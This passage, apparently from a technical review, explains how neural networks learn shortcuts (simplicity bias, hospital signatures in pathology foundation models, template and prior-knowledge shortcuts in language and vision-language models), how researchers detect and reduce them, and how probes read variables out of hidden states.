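The theorem shows that, for large d, with probability at least 1 − d^(−C), where C is a large constant, the trained network's accuracy is at least 1 − d^(−C) on the majority group and at most d^(−C), or nearly zero, on the minority group. Training takes about as many steps as the same kind of network needs to learn XOR when there is no shortcut.

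The same phases appeared in a simulation with 100 inputs, 10 hidden units, λ = 0.1, a learning rate of 0.05, initial weights of size 0.01 and batches of 5,000 examples.

The theorem's most restrictive condition is that λ must be much smaller than 1/log d. The share of exceptions must therefore shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows, whereas in a real collection of photographs it is fixed. The condition also gives no cut-off for a given d. For 100 inputs, 1/log d is about 0.22, and whether a λ of 0.1 counts as "much smaller" is a matter of judgement.

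The outcome appears to differ when λ stays constant. The shortcut should stop growing when γ reaches log((1 − λ)/λ), the same value as for the ruler. In simulations with larger λ, the weights on x₃ rose and then fell, and several hidden units learned the XOR signal at around step 500. In runs with 50 hidden units, the network eventually classified both groups perfectly. It kept the shortcut, with some units specialising in the signal and others in x₃.

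LaBonte and Muthukumar have not proved this for a whole network, but they calculate the timing for an idealised single unit. If γ* = log((1 − λ)/λ) and the signal component starts at w₀, it overtakes the shortcut after a time of about

log(√γ*/w₀) / (2λ(1 − λ)γ*),

in units of 1/η steps. The denominator contains 2λ(1 − λ), the pull that exceptions maintain in the ruler example. For w₀ = 0.01, the time is 13 when 10% of the examples are exceptions, 59 when 1% are, and 404 when 0.1% are. A strong shortcut might therefore only delay the true rule, but the delay can easily be longer than the training run.

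The analysis covers only two-layer networks, inputs of ±1, and one shortcut competing with one true feature. Every batch is new, so the network can't memorise the exceptions, which the networks of Shah and colleagues probably did. On a finite dataset, a network could memorise them and stop moving towards the true rule before learning it. The simulations agree with earlier experiments in *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024), which varied the complexity of both features. According to LaBonte and Muthukumar's summary, easier shortcuts delayed learning of the true feature more, and networks kept the shortcut in a separate group of units after learning the true feature. Some methods for removing shortcuts depend on that separation.

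### Unequal shares of the hidden state

Complexity and learning order also affect features that don't compete. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to output two features of a list of 32 bits. The easy feature was the value of one bit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other bits was odd. The networks learned the easy feature almost immediately and the hard one later, and eventually computed both perfectly on new inputs.

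The researchers then measured how much of the variance in the last hidden layer each feature explained. They fitted a linear function that predicted the hidden state from the feature, the reverse of what a probe does, and calculated R². *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in such a network the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one around 5%. A tenfold difference in variance means that switching the easy feature moves the hidden state about √10, or 3.2, times as far as switching the hard one. The easy feature's share kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while the network was learning the hard one.

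Learning order explains part of the gap, which narrowed but didn't close when the researchers trained a network on the hard feature first. Another part arises because a network can compute a complex feature in several ways. For example, it can compute "exactly one of X and Y" as "X or Y, but not both" or as "X without Y, or Y without X", and these leave different intermediate results in the hidden state. The gap disappeared only when the researchers both trained on the hard feature first and counted all the variance that came from that feature's four input bits.

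Frequency also affects how much variance a feature takes up. Features present in 10% of examples took up less variance than equally complex ones present in 50%, although the network learned both perfectly. *Position* raises the possibility that the underlying bias is towards frequent patterns, and that simple patterns merely happen to be common in nature or in the data people collect. The main experiment is some evidence against this, because its easy and hard features were equally common. But it isn't conclusive, since each combination of the hard feature's four bits appeared in only one example in sixteen.

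These imbalances can mislead researchers who study a network through the largest directions in its hidden states. Principal component analysis, for example, ranks perpendicular directions by how much the hidden states vary along them. In a plot of the top two components, the hidden states formed two clusters that matched the easy feature and showed almost no trace of the hard one. When the researchers kept only those two components, the network still got the easy feature right every time but did no better than chance on the hard one, and it needed at least four components to improve. Counting how many dimensions account for 95% of the variance, as Shai and colleagues did for factored representations, carries a similar risk, because the remaining 5% could contain a whole feature.

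Comparisons between networks can mislead in the same way. Two networks that computed the same kind of hard feature could look less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy ones. Lampinen and colleagues expect sparse autoencoders to have this problem too. These tools break hidden states into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They are trained to minimise squared error, which rewards them most for reconstructing high-variance features.

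A feature can be important to the network even if it accounts for a small share of the variance. When the researchers shifted the hidden state along either feature's direction, they could flip the network's answer about that feature for every input without changing its answer about the other, and the hard feature needed the smaller shift. The imbalance in variance can still influence later training. The researchers trained new classifiers on the hidden states to predict a label that the two features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied more on the easy one.

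The bias towards easy features has exceptions. In pictures of single objects, colour was the easiest property to learn and shape the hardest. Yet ResNets, a common type of image network, represented shape more strongly than colour. Small networks trained with the optimiser Adam and moderate dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, ended up slightly favouring the hard feature.

Work on more realistic data provides some support. Thomas Fel and colleagues found that a ResNet trained on ImageNet tended to learn simpler features earlier, and that these features also tended to matter more for its decisions. But Lampinen and Hermann co-authored that work, and the 2025 paper reviews the original experiments, so neither is an independent replication.

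### When the simple rule is the true one

A preference for simple features helps when the true rule is simpler than the alternatives, as in Zhang and colleagues' theorem about low-degree solutions. Similarly, Pezeshki and colleagues argue that starvation can protect a network from overfitting if the dominant feature also holds in new data, because little gradient remains for learning weaker patterns, such as stray hairs that match the labels by chance.

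A small change in the data can decide whether the bias helps. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares SGD with Muon, an optimiser that learns different features at more even rates. The experiment used handwritten digits with an added pixel that predicted the label only in the training data. SGD did better when the pixel was faint, because it concentrated on the digit, which was then the dominant feature. When the pixel was bright, SGD concentrated on the pixel instead, and Muon did better. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares SGD with Adam on artificial data in which the shortcut was always simpler than the true rule. SGD relied heavily on the shortcut, while Adam made more use of the true features.

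The amount of data matters as well. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, compare a network to someone who has to transmit the training labels in as few bits as possible, and who must first describe the rule used to predict them. If describing a rule takes L bits and its imperfect predictions cost an average of D extra bits per label, the total for N examples is

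L + N·D.

Suppose a shortcut has L = 100 and D = 0.35, and the true rule has L = 1,000 and D = 0.05. The true rule has the lower total, L + ND, once N exceeds 900/0.3 = 3,000. A complicated rule that also exploits quirks of the particular clinics in the dataset, with L = 10,000 and D = 0, has the lowest total once N exceeds 9,000/0.05 = 180,000. The preference for simplicity therefore favours the shortcut below 3,000 examples and the true rule between 3,000 and 180,000. Above 180,000, it is too weak to keep the network from using the quirks, which may not hold at another clinic.

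Marty and colleagues tested this by training networks to judge whether a handwritten digit was below or above 5. In one set of experiments, the digit's colour was a simple shortcut. In another, the images carried watermarks that were highly predictive, but only for a network that memorised many arbitrary patterns. Across these experiments, the dataset sizes at which networks switched features correlated with the predicted sizes at 0.976. In the watermark experiments, networks relied most on the digit's shape at intermediate amounts of data, and less as the data increased further. However, the networks shifted gradually, whereas the theory predicts sudden switches.

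The theory also doesn't explain what makes a feature simple. To estimate L, the researchers trained networks on each feature alone and added up the extra loss on new examples until the network had learned it. This defines a simple feature as one that a network can learn from few examples, but it doesn't explain why colour should need fewer examples than shape.

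## Shortcuts in trained models and attempts to remove them

Ordinary test data usually contain the same spurious correlations as the training data, so they seldom reveal a shortcut. To find one, researchers need examples where the shortcut and the intended rule give different answers. They can look for these in existing data, make them by editing images or text, or collect them from other sources.

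### How researchers detect shortcuts

Suppose a network classifies microscope images of tissue as malignant or normal. Its test images come from two hospitals, A and B. Most images from A show malignant tissue, and most from B show normal tissue.

| Group | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant, hospital A | 4,750 | 4,655 | 98% |
| Normal, hospital A | 250 | 150 | 60% |
| Malignant, hospital B | 250 | 100 | 40% |
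| Normal, hospital B | 4,750 | 4,655 | 98% |
| All images | 10,000 | 9,560 | 95.6% |

The average accuracy is 95.6%, but the worst-group accuracy, meaning accuracy in the group where the network does worst, is only 40%. Splitting the results by diagnosis or by hospital alone would not reveal the problem, because the network is right about 95.1% of all malignant images and 95.1% of all images from hospital B. A rule that ignored the tissue and called everything from hospital A malignant and everything from hospital B normal would score 95%, so the average is a poor measure of how well the network recognizes cancer. If the four groups were equally common, the network's accuracy would be 74%.

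Worst-group accuracy can be computed only if someone has recorded the attribute behind the shortcut. It is also noisy when the group is small. The standard error of the 40% figure is about 3 percentage points if the group has 250 images and about 10 points if it has 25.

Researchers can also vary the strength of the correlation and see how the network's performance changes. Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) did this in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*. They trained networks to detect artery disease in photoacoustic images, which map blood in tissue using laser pulses and ultrasound. The images came from two devices of the same model. They measured the link between device and disease with the phi coefficient, which is 0 when there is no link and 1 or −1 when the device determines the diagnosis. If both devices and both diagnoses are equally common,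 a coefficient of 0.5 or −0.5 means that 75% of the patients on one device have the disease, compared with 25% on the other.

A network trained with a correlation of that size did well when the test data had the same correlation or a stronger one. Its performance fell as Bender and colleagues weakened the correlation and then reversed it, while a network trained without the correlation performed about equally well throughout. A network trained with a perfect correlation diagnosed disease in every patient on one device and none on the other.

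A counterfactual edit changes one feature of an example and leaves the rest alone. For example, adding a ruler to a photograph of a skin lesion should not change the network's diagnosis. If it does, the network is relying on a shortcut. An edit can also alter the feature that should matter, and then the answer should change. Either way, the conclusion depends on the edit leaving no other traces that could affect the network.

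Masking hides the part of an image that should determine the answer. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) trained networks to detect five conditions using a collection of 93,203 chest X-rays. They trained and tested some networks on X-rays with a rectangle covering the lungs. The lowest AUC for these networks was 0.74, for pneumonia. A simple model given only the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the X-ray scored 0.60 on pneumonia, so the networks must have used further information from outside the lungs. Networks trained on full images also did better on X-rays with the lungs removed than on X-rays showing only the lungs.

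Some of those clues may be legitimate. An enlarged heart, one of the five conditions, lies partly outside the lungs, and fluid around the lungs can remain visible at the edge of a mask. A network trained on full images also had no training examples of lungs on a black background, so a low score on such images doesn't prove that it makes no use of the lungs.

Sourget and colleagues got a more reassuring result with photographs of the eye. Doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. Networks given images without the disc had an AUC of 0.58 or less, close to guessing, while networks given only the disc reached 0.78. But the networks also responded to the disc's size, which by itself is not a sign of glaucoma, and covering the disc can't reveal a shortcut inside it. When the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area for one of the two diagnoses, the AUC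 rose to 1.

The most realistic test uses data from a new source. Ebbert and Della Corte (2025), in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, graded prostate cancer from the hidden states of seven pathology models, using nine slides from nine patients. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each image the most common label among the most similar training images, was right 72% to 80% of the time when it had seen other parts of the same slide, but only 47% to 60% of the time on a new slide. Shortcuts probably explain part of this drop, but tissue from different patients also differs for real biological reasons. All nine slides came from one institution, so the experiment did not test differences between hospitals.

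The hidden states of HistoEncoder, a model trained only on prostate tissue, revealed most clearly which slide an image came from, but they also gave the best results on new slides. The slide could be identified from them 90% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. A network can therefore represent the source of an image without that information dominating its other uses.

This is a problem for methods that look for shortcuts in hidden states without testing the network's behaviour. *SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) combined many such methods, which check whether hidden states contain information about an attribute, such as sex, beyond what the diagnosis explains. Three of the methods detected a shortcut in every set of artificial hidden states that contained none. Requiring at least seven of twelve methods to agree removed the false alarms.

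### Hospital signatures in pathology models

Pathology foundation models are large networks trained on huge collections of tissue images, mostly without diagnoses. Other developers then train small classifiers on the models' hidden states to detect particular cancers or predict how a disease will progress. Laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue differently, which leaves a signature in every image. The signature is medically irrelevant, but a training method that rewards capturing recurring structure encourages the network to represent it.

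de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, introduced the robustness index to measure whether biology or the hospital matters more in a representation. For every image, they found the 50 others with the most similar hidden states and calculated

R = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same hospital),

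adding up the counts over all images before dividing. If R is below 1, images from one hospital resemble each other more than images of one cancer do.

They applied the index to ten models, using 2,000 images of five cancer types from five medical centres. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. UNI2-h scored 0.93 and Phikon-v2 0.74. A simple classifier could identify the medical centre from Phikon-v2's hidden states with 99.3% accuracy, but the cancer type with only 83%.

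de Jong and colleagues also showed that the hospital signature contributed to errors. They took images that a nearest-neighbour classifier had misclassified and looked at the neighbours responsible for the wrong answer. In a comparison where chance would put 20% of these neighbours at the same hospital as the misclassified image, the figure for the closest ones was over 95% in Phikon-v2.

A larger comparison, by Jonah Kömen and colleagues, covered 20 models, 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. According to BIFOLD, one of the research institutes involved, the models' hidden states predicted the source hospital with 88% to 98% accuracy. In one case, a classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital the classifier had associated with healthy tissue. Models trained on more varied data did better, as did models that combined images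 with written reports.

This comparison, known as PathoROB, uses a different version of the index. It ignores neighbours that share both the class and the hospital, because they could be similar for either reason. If SO is the number of neighbours with the same class from other hospitals, and OS is the number with another class from the same hospital, then

robustness index = SO / (SO + OS).

The new index ranges from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.5 means that biology and hospital are equally strong. Suppose that 25 of an image's 50 neighbours share both its class and its hospital, 5 share only the class, 15 share only the hospital and 5 share neither. The original index is 30/40 = 0.75, and the new one is 5/20 = 0.25, so scores on the two versions are not comparable. Ebbert and Della Corte report that the 20 models scored between 0.463 and 0.877 on the new index.

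Leaving out the ambiguous neighbours can mean that the index compares models on different images. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, recalculated the index on Camelyon, a collection of lymph-node images from breast-cancer patients. With 11 neighbours per image, most images had no neighbour of either informative kind, and only 10% to 46% of the images counted towards the score, depending on the model.

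Their alternative gives every image a score. It searches outwards from the image until it has found five images of each informative kind, then compares their average distances. The resulting ranking of models had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the index's ranking, which suggests that the missing images hadn't distorted the order much. But the individual scores showed weaknesses that the pooled index hides. Even in the best model by this measure, the hospital mattered at least as much as the biology for 9% of the images, and in the worst it did for 99%.

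Grisi and colleagues also found that the hidden states of all 20 models contained information about both the tumour and the hospital. Nearest-neighbour classifiers identified tumours with 93% to 99% accuracy and the hospital with 91% to 100% accuracy. The models differed mainly in which of the two more strongly influenced the distances between images. Models with better scores also lost less performance when the researchers trained simple classifiers on data in which hospital and diagnosis were correlated.

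A model with a strong hospital signature can still be useful elsewhere. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* (2026) tested seven models on soft-tissue tumours under controlled changes of stain and scanner. Some, including UNI-v2 and Virchow, performed fairly well, especially when the training data for the final classifier included a few slides with different stains.

### Shortcuts in language and vision-language models

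Language models can learn to associate a subject area with a grammatical structure. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, tested this by further training OLMo 2 models, with 1 billion to 13 billion weights, on facts from Wikipedia. Each subject area had its own syntactic template, a fixed sequence of parts of speech. For example, every fact about which country a place belongs to had one grammatical form, and every fact about the genre of a work had another. The sentences stated only that two things were related, so that the wording gave no hint of the subject.

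The models completed a fact correctly 92% to 94% of the time when it came in its usual template, but 40% to 51% of the time when it came in the template of another subject area. The largest model, whose accuracy fell from 94% to 40%, did no better than the smallest.

When Shaib and colleagues replaced key words in the usual template with their opposites, the models still gave the original answer at least 90% of the time, although the sentence now meant something else. But the template was not enough by itself, since accuracy fell to 24% or less when the researchers filled it with random words of the right grammatical types.

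These models learned from data in which subject and syntax were perfectly correlated, unlike in ordinary text. The evidence from models without this extra training is mixed. When prompts reworded with synonyms used another subject area's template, the score of OLMo 2 with 7 billion weights fell from 85% to 48% on judging the sentiment of tweets and from 61% to 46% on a test of logical relations between sentences. Llama 4 Maverick, a larger model, stayed at 33% on the first task and fell only from 84% to 81% on the second.

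Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, can make a similar mistake with familiar objects. When asked how many legs a dog in a photograph has, a model can nearly always answer "four" correctly without counting. Vo and colleagues (2026) altered pictures of familiar things, for example by adding a leg to an animal or a stripe to a logo, and models tended to report the usual number (described in *MissingBench-Verified*, Luo, Guo and colleagues, 2026).

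Luo and colleagues did the reverse, editing 452 photographs of ordinary objects to remove one part that the object needs in order to work, such as the handlebar of a bicycle or the spout of a kettle. They then asked nine models released in 2026 whether the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible. The models answered correctly for 94% to 100% of the original photographs but only 40% to 70% of the edited ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best on the edited photographs, at 70%, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 54% and GPT-6.1 Sol 47%. People scored 98%, though that figure is somewhat inflated because their answers had helped decide which images needed editing again.

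The wording of the question could have suggested that the part was there. To check this, the researchers asked five of the models to list every visible part, using a prompt that named none. The models ranked in the same order as before. They left out 10% to 14% of the parts that were present and listed 20% to 49% of the parts that were missing.

After each model had answered, Luo and colleagues gave it a report from a simulated object detector saying that the part had not been found, and asked it to reconsider. Between 44% and 85% of the wrong answers stayed wrong. All nine models answered wrongly on 73 of the photographs. These results are consistent with the models relying on what an object usually has, but poor perception of small details could also explain them.

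Other recent tests confirm that perception is a weak point but don't show whether shortcuts are the cause. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026) consists of 544 questions that are easy for people, grouped into families of four similar questions. The 18 models tested could solve nearly every question in at least one of several tries, but their answers were often inconsistent across repeated tries and small changes to the question. The inconsistency was concentrated in basic visual perception, where extra reasoning helped little. Even a low error rate produces some inconsistency. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get all four questions in a family right only about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses, using 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, including counting questions. A test can identify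 a shortcut only if it shows what the model relied on instead, for example by comparing its answers on an original photograph and an edited one.

### Giving rare groups more weight

The simplest repair is to change how much each training example counts. Suppose the table above describes a training set. If N is the number of images and n_g is the number in group g, each image in that group gets the weight

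w_g = N / (4n_g).

The weight is 0.53 for images in the two large groups and 10 for those in the two small ones. Each group then supplies a quarter of the total weight, so the hospital no longer predicts the diagnosis in the weighted data.

This makes the training set less informative in other ways, because a few images carry so much of the weight. A standard estimate of the effective number of examples, (Σw)²/Σw², falls from 10,000 to 1,900. Discarding images until every group has 250 would also remove the correlation, but would leave only 1,000 images.

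Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, adjusts the weights during training. It looks for the network weights θ that solve

min_θ max_g L_g(θ),

where L_g is the average loss in group g. In practice, it keeps increasing the weight of whichever groups have the highest loss. This helps when some groups are harder than others and equal weights would still leave one behind.

Both methods assume that developers know the relevant groups and have a group label for every training example. They can also fail if the network memorises the exceptions. Once an image has a margin of 10, the gradient of the logistic loss with respect to the margin has a magnitude of only 0.000045. Multiplying it by 19, the ratio between the two weights above, raises it to only 0.0009. For this reason, developers often combine reweighting with early stopping or a strong penalty on large network weights.

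Just Train Twice tries to find the rare groups without group labels. Developers first train a network for a short time and collect the training examples it gets wrong. They then train a second network from scratch and give those examples more weight. The method assumes that the first network relies on the shortcut and therefore makes mistakes mostly on examples where the shortcut fails.

If the first network made the errors in the table, it would get 440 images wrong: 250 from the two small groups and 190 from the two large ones. The small groups make up 5% of the data but 57% of the errors. Giving every error a weight of 20 raises their share of the total weight to

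(250 × 20 + 250) / (440 × 20 + 9,560) = 29%.

Retraining with extra emphasis on the examples that a first training run got wrong weakens the correlation between the shortcut and the label without removing it. The result depends heavily on the length of the first run. If it is too short, the mistakes have little to do with the shortcut, and if it is too long, the network may have memorised the exceptions and made no mistakes on them. Mislabelled images are another problem, because a good network's correct answers on them count as mistakes, which the method then emphasises. Developers usually choose the settings by measuring worst-group accuracy on a smaller set of examples with group labels, so the method reduces the need for such labels but seldom eliminates it.

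### Retraining only the last layer

In last-layer retraining, developers freeze every layer except the last, which turns the final hidden state into an answer, and fit a new last layer to data in which the groups are balanced.

For example, a hidden state might contain two numbers: t, which is +1 for malignant tissue and −1 for normal tissue, and s, which is +1 for hospital A and −1 for hospital B. Suppose the original last layer computes 3s + t and calls the tissue malignant if the result is positive. It classifies the two large groups correctly, malignant tissue from hospital A and normal tissue from hospital B. But malignant tissue from hospital B gets −3 + 1 = −2, so the layer calls it normal. In balanced data, s doesn't help predict the diagnosis, so a new last layer trained on that data gives s a weight near zero and relies on t. It then classifies all four groups correctly, although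 the hidden states haven't changed.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson showed in 2022 that this simple method could match or beat more complicated ones on standard tests for spurious correlations, including the photographs of land and water birds. The networks had relied on a strong shortcut in their training data, but their hidden states still contained the features needed to answer without it. A network's mistakes can therefore make its representation look worse than it is, because the intended feature may be present and easy to read but have too little influence on the answer.

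Earlier training may partly explain this result. The networks in the bird experiments had learned to recognise ordinary objects in ImageNet before they saw the skewed data. They may have kept useful features that they would not have learned from that data alone.

Retraining the last layer can't recover a feature that the hidden state lacks. A strong shortcut can prevent a network from learning such a feature by removing most of the training signal for it. Retraining can also fail when the hidden state contains the feature in a form that the last layer can't use. Suppose the hidden state were the single number 3s + t, where s is 1 or −1 depending on the shortcut, and t is 1 for malignant tissue and −1 for normal tissue. Malignant tissue would then be at 4 and −2 and normal tissue at 2 and −4, so no single cut-off could separate them. A more flexible classifier could, but it would need more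 balanced data and might learn new shortcuts.

Even a successful repair leaves the shortcut in the hidden state. A new classifier trained on the same hidden states with skewed data may learn to rely on the hospital again. As Lampinen and colleagues found with easy and hard features, a new classifier tends to rely on the feature that accounts for more of the variance.

It is unclear whether the errors about missing parts have the same explanation. In one open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, Luo and colleagues used a linear probe on the hidden state to distinguish edited photographs from originals. The probe's AUC was 0.89 to 0.94 from the second layer on, compared with 0.82 for the model's own immediate answer. The model may have registered that the part was missing but given this too little weight. But the probe may instead have detected traces of the editing. When the researchers probed only the hidden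 states for one area of the image, an area far from the missing part worked as well (AUC 0.734) as the place where the part had been (0.727).

### Correcting for the site

If the shortcut comes from the scanner or the stain, developers can try to remove that signal before training a classifier. They may adjust the colours of the images, or subtract the average hidden state of each hospital's images from the hidden state of each image. Subtraction assumes that each hospital shifts the hidden states of all its images by the same amount, and that the hospitals have a similar mix of cases.

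The second assumption fails in the same situation that produces shortcuts. Suppose one number in the hidden state is 1 for malignant tissue and 0 for normal tissue, and hospital A's scanner adds 2. If 90% of A's images and 10% of B's show malignant tissue, the averages are 2.9 for A and 0.1 for B. Subtracting each hospital's average from its own images leaves malignant tissue at 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B, and normal tissue at −0.9 for A and −0.1 for B. Malignant tissue from A and normal tissue from B are now only 0.2 apart instead of 1, because the correction removed the 0.8 difference between the hospitals' rates of malignant tissue along with the scanner's contribution.

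Such corrections reduce the signal without removing it. Bender and colleagues corrected their images for broken sensors, background noise and other known differences between the devices. The statistical dependence between image and device fell from 0.440 to 0.189, while that between image and disease stayed at about 0.04. A network could still tell the devices apart perfectly, and nearly perfectly from patches 3 millimetres wide. Ebbert and Della Corte report that performance still dropped across hospitals when Kömen and colleagues tried correcting both the images and the hidden states of pathology models.

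A more thorough approach is to train the foundation model itself to ignore the stain and scanner. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes a method called SPECTRA that uses a public collection of the same tissue samples prepared with 13 stains and scanned on seven scanners. Training shows the network an image of one spot of tissue, and 900 images of different spots that all have a different stain or scanner from the first. One of the 900 shows the same spot. Leaving out some weights for similar tissue, the loss is

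−log [exp(s₊/0.07) / Σ exp(sⱼ/0.07)],

where s₊ is the similarity between the hidden states of the matching pair, and the sum runs over all 900 candidates. If the match has a similarity of 0.8 and the others 0.6, the network gives the match a probability of only 0.02. With similarities of 0.9 and 0.2, the probability is 0.96. Because all the candidates have the same stain and scanner, those properties can't help the network to find the match. It has to use the tissue.

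The training data need no diagnoses or group labels, but the method requires images of the same tissue prepared and scanned in several ways. The network can learn to ignore only the differences that appear among those images, so differences between hospitals' patients, for instance, would remain.

SPECTRA raised the robustness index, which runs from 0 to 1, by between 0.05 and 0.37 for all seven models tested. Phikon-v2 improved from 0.47 to 0.84, and four of the others ended at about 0.91. The researchers also used this index to decide when to stop training, so the gains look somewhat larger than they would on a fresh test. Results on other tasks are better evidence. Every model improved in its average accuracy at predicting gene activity and in its average AUC on 38 classification tasks. Calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy, got worse for several models.

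*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the company Waiv, had reported similar results for ten models a few months earlier. The average index rose from 0.72 to 0.87, and all ten models improved in average performance on 63 clinical tasks. The change was clearest in Phikon-v2's hidden states for the Camelyon images. Before fine-tuning, they clustered by hospital, with no relation to whether the tissue contained cancer. Afterwards, the clusters largely matched the presence of cancer and had almost no relation to the hospital, although none of these hospitals had supplied images for the fine-tuning. An older model, Phikon, improved much less on the same images, from 0.01 to 0.24.

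The company released two of the fine-tuned models, but as of September 2026 it had not described the training method, so other researchers can't reproduce the work or apply the method to the remaining eight.

The experiments also suggest why correcting only the final hidden states may not be enough. When Filiot and colleagues plotted one model's final hidden states, changing the scanner seemed to shift them all by about the same amount, which subtraction could undo. But matching images of the same tissue across scanners worked well only in the last few layers of the original model, while in the fine-tuned model it started working well about eight layers earlier. The researchers conclude that the correction has to reach deep into the network. The experiment didn't compare fine-tuning directly with subtraction, so it doesn't show how much subtraction alone would have achieved.

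Accuracy improved along with robustness, which is encouraging because removing the hospital signature could also have removed useful biological information. Filiot and colleagues suggest that the signature had acted as noise for the classifiers trained on the hidden states. They also acknowledge that the robustness index is only a stand-in for what matters to patients, which is whether predictions about tumours or survival remain accurate at another laboratory.

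## Reading variables out of hidden states with probes

The classifiers that identified hospitals from the hidden states of pathology models were probes. Probing is a common way to find out what a network represents, but a probe can also score highly because the variable is easy to predict from the raw input or because the probe itself learned to compute it.

### A probing study step by step

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), Poulis, Crovella and Terzi used probes to study whether language models represent the truth of a statement. Such a study starts with inputs for which the researchers know the variable's value, in this case whether each statement is true. Their simplest set had 1,594 statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true. They ran each statement through a frozen copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, and saved each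 layer's hidden state, a list of 4,096 numbers, at the final full stop, where the model can draw on the whole sentence.

They then trained a separate linear probe for each layer. If h is a hidden state and μ is the average hidden state of the training statements, the probe's probability that the statement is true is

p = 1/(1 + e^(−w·(h − μ))).

Gradient descent adjusts only the probe's weights w, using the classifier's usual −log p loss. These weights define a direction in the space of hidden states that researchers call a truth direction.

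Poulis and colleagues trained the probes on 1,116 statements and tested them on the other 478. Testing on separate data is essential because a probe with 4,096 weights can fit almost any labels for 1,116 statements, including random ones. Related examples should also stay on the same side of the split, or the probe can score well just because the test examples resemble the training ones. Researchers who want to report only the best layer need a third set of examples for choosing that layer, since the best of 32 noisy scores will usually be too high.

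For the city statements, the probes' AUC for telling true statements from false ones was almost perfect from the fourth layer on. For sums such as "37 + 15 = 52", AUC peaked in much later layers, which fits other evidence that language models do arithmetic in their middle and late layers. For a numerical variable, researchers fit a linear regression instead and report R². They can also use a small neural network as a nonlinear probe.

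### What the probe could have done by itself

Suppose a hidden state contains two bits, each +1 or −1, and researchers probe for whether the bits differ. This is the XOR problem, so a linear probe does no better than chance. A nonlinear probe with four hidden units can score 100% by computing the answer itself, but this would show only that the network had preserved both bits.

A probe with unlimited capacity would predict a variable at least as well from the raw input as from the hidden state, because a network can't add information about the variable that was in neither its input nor its weights. Probing therefore mainly tests how easily a simple predictor can extract the variable. Linear probes reduce the risk that the probe computes the variable itself instead of reading it from the hidden state, but they can still memorise their training examples.

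Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to measure this. They assigned each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, and trained the probe to predict it. The network wasn't trained on these labels, so a high score shows how well the probe can memorise words. If a probe identified parts of speech with 97% accuracy and random labels with 92%, its success would be weak evidence that the network represents parts of speech. A simpler probe that scored 95% and 70% would be stronger evidence, despite its lower accuracy.

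In 2020, Voita and Titov proposed measuring description length, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. One version sends the labels in blocks. After each block, the receiver trains a probe on all the labels so far, and the better that probe predicts the next block, the fewer bits the block takes. For example, 1,000 balanced yes-or-no labels take 1,000 bits to send without any prediction. If a probe needs 100 labels before it predicts well enough to send the rest at 0.1 bits each, the total is 100 + 900 × 0.1 = 190 bits. If it needs 500 labels to become equally accurate, the total is 550 bits. The probe ends up equally accurate in both cases, but the variable is easier to extract in the first.

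A third control is to probe a network with the same architecture but random weights. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, using statements about which class an animal belongs to. Four kinds of probe all reached an AUC of 1.0 on Llama-3.1-8B. With random weights, their AUCs fell to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the probes relied on something the model had learned in training.

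### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Even with these controls, a score such as 0.6 is hard to interpret without knowing what scores were possible. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares every probe score with two others. The floor is the best score that a predictor could reach from a restricted part of the input, which the researcher specifies. The ceiling is the best score it could reach from the whole input. The difference between them is the headroom, and the share of it that a probe recovers is

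U = (probe − floor)/(ceiling − floor).

Garg tested the idea on small transformers trained to combine the results of several studies of one effect, as in a medical meta-analysis. Each study reports an estimate and its sampling variance σᵢ², which reflects the study's limited size. The true effect also varies between studies, with variance τ², which isn't in the input. A good estimator gives study i the weight 1/(σᵢ² + τ²), so the network has to infer τ² from the spread of the estimates. Garg probed for the logarithm of the sum of these weights.

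The sampling variances alone predicted this quantity with an R² of only 0.01, which is the floor. The ceiling, from the variances and the estimates together, was 0.82, because a limited number of estimates reveals τ² only roughly. The probe's R² was 0.64, so

U = (0.64 − 0.01)/(0.82 − 0.01) = 0.78.

Garg then tested the largest network on data in which sampling variance made up most of the scatter. The probe's R² fell to 0.40, which looks as though the representation had deteriorated. But the floor was now 0.09 and the ceiling 0.47, which gives

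U = (0.40 − 0.09)/(0.47 − 0.09) = 0.82.

The raw score fell because the data carried less information about τ². If σᵢ² is 0.1, raising τ² from 1 to 2 nearly doubles the variance of the estimates, from 1.1 to 2.1. If σᵢ² is 10, the same change raises the variance only from 11 to 12, which is hard to detect in a handful of studies. The weights also depend less on τ² when σᵢ² is large, so the floor rose slightly.

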